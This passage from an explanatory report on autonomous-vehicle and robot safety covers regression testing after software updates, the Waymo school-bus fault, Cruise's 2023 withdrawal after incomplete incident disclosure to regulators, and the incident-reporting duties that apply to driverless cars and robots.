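None of these methods tests the remote assistant who answered no. The company could test assistants by mixing recorded clips into their normal work without telling them which requests are tests. About 1,500 clips without a wrong answer would support an error rate below 1 in 500. The clips should include difficult scenes, such as a bus with low sun behind it, because assistants are most likely to receive requests about scenes the software found unclear.

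Once the new software has passed these tests, the company can install it in part of the fleet, with safety drivers on school routes, and count real encounters. The earlier results cannot simply be added together to reach 30,000, because a simulated bus and a real one are not equal evidence. But those results are a reason to start counting on the road, where the final evidence has to come from.

### How a later update can undo a fix

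The school-bus fault began when Waymo updated a different part of the software, which predicts what other road users will do. After the update, an existing feature that had not previously caused the problem began to send cars past stopped buses. Koopman concludes that if the behaviour was new in autumn 2025, the many safe miles driven with earlier software had not predicted it.

Retraining makes such side effects more likely, because it can change the weights an earlier correction relied on. Suppose a company has made 40 corrections, and each has a 2% chance of failing after a major retraining. If these failures are independent, the chance that at least one correction fails is about 55%.

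Engineers guard against this with regression tests, which rerun the scenario behind every known failure on each new version. They should also keep some variants of each scenario out of the training data. For the school-bus fault, these might include a bus from another maker, a stop arm half hidden by a lorry or a child on the far side of the road.

Correcting how cars handle one hazard can also make another worse. The freeway update gave work zones more weight relative to other hazards, so engineers should check whether cars now brake too late for a stopped vehicle near the cones. Similarly, cars that wait longer for school buses may block ambulances more often. Each correction therefore needs one indicator for the hazard it addresses and another for the hazard it might make worse.

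Frequent updates also limit how much engineers can learn from road data about any one version. If the company in the example replaces its software every 30 school days, each version meets only 6,000 stopped buses. Even with no failures, that is enough to support a failure rate below 1 in 2,000, but not below 1 in 10,000. To combine data from several versions, the company has to show that the changes between them could not affect how the cars respond to school buses. Engineers can easily get this wrong, as Waymo's August update shows.

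### Cruise's withdrawal in 2023

A company also has to tell regulators what went wrong, including details the regulators have not asked about. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, failed to do this after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

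Cruise staff met the DMV the next day. The agency later said the staff had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video, and that staff had relied on the video instead of explaining what happened. The firm did not conclude that staff had intended to deceive the agency, but it criticised the company's leadership and its hostile attitude to regulators.

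On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it judged that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise withdrew its driverless cars across the United States, and it then recalled 950 vehicles to correct the pull-over. In 2024, it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. Cruise never resumed its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

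The software fault was serious, but Cruise had a fix within weeks. Cruise's incomplete account did more lasting damage, because regulators rely on a company's own description of what its cars did and why, and they had no comparable source for judging its next safety claim.

### Reporting duties for vehicles and robots

The law treats incidents with driverless cars and with robots very differently. The table summarises the main duties.

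| Machine | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car in the US | Company | Crash with a death, hospital treatment, an inflated airbag or a struck pedestrian or cyclist | 5 days |
| Robot in a US workplace | Employer | Death | 8 hours |
| Robot in a US workplace | Employer | Hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | 24 hours |
| Home robot in the US | Maker, importer or seller | Information that suggests a defect with a substantial risk of injury | 24 hours |
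| Machine under the EU's Machinery Regulation | Maker | Reason to believe that the machine presents a risk | Immediately |

Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened and filed the report required by the vehicle rule five days later, the same day the agency opened its investigation. The rule did not cover the school-bus violations because they involved no crash, and NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media.

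Some authorities have begun to close this gap. Zoox must report traffic citations to NHTSA every month as a condition of its exemption. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass the notice on to the DMV. Koopman proposes giving automated vehicles penalty points, as some states do with human drivers, so that repeated violations automatically lead to a restriction.

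Workplace rules for robots set shorter reporting deadlines, but the employer reports the injury, and the maker may never hear of it. The employer does not have to report near misses or state which software version the robot was running. Suppose a maker has sold mobile robots to 500 warehouses, and a retrained network starts failing to detect people in reflective vests. If 20 warehouses each have one near miss, the staff at each see only one odd event, and nobody reports anything to an authority.

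Makers can obtain this information through their sales contracts, in which customers could agree to report each protective stop and near miss, along with the software version and the hours the robot worked near people. Some customers will object that these records reveal how their business runs, or could be used as evidence against them after an accident. Makers can reduce the first concern by collecting only short extracts around each event, but the second will remain as long as reporting near misses is voluntary.
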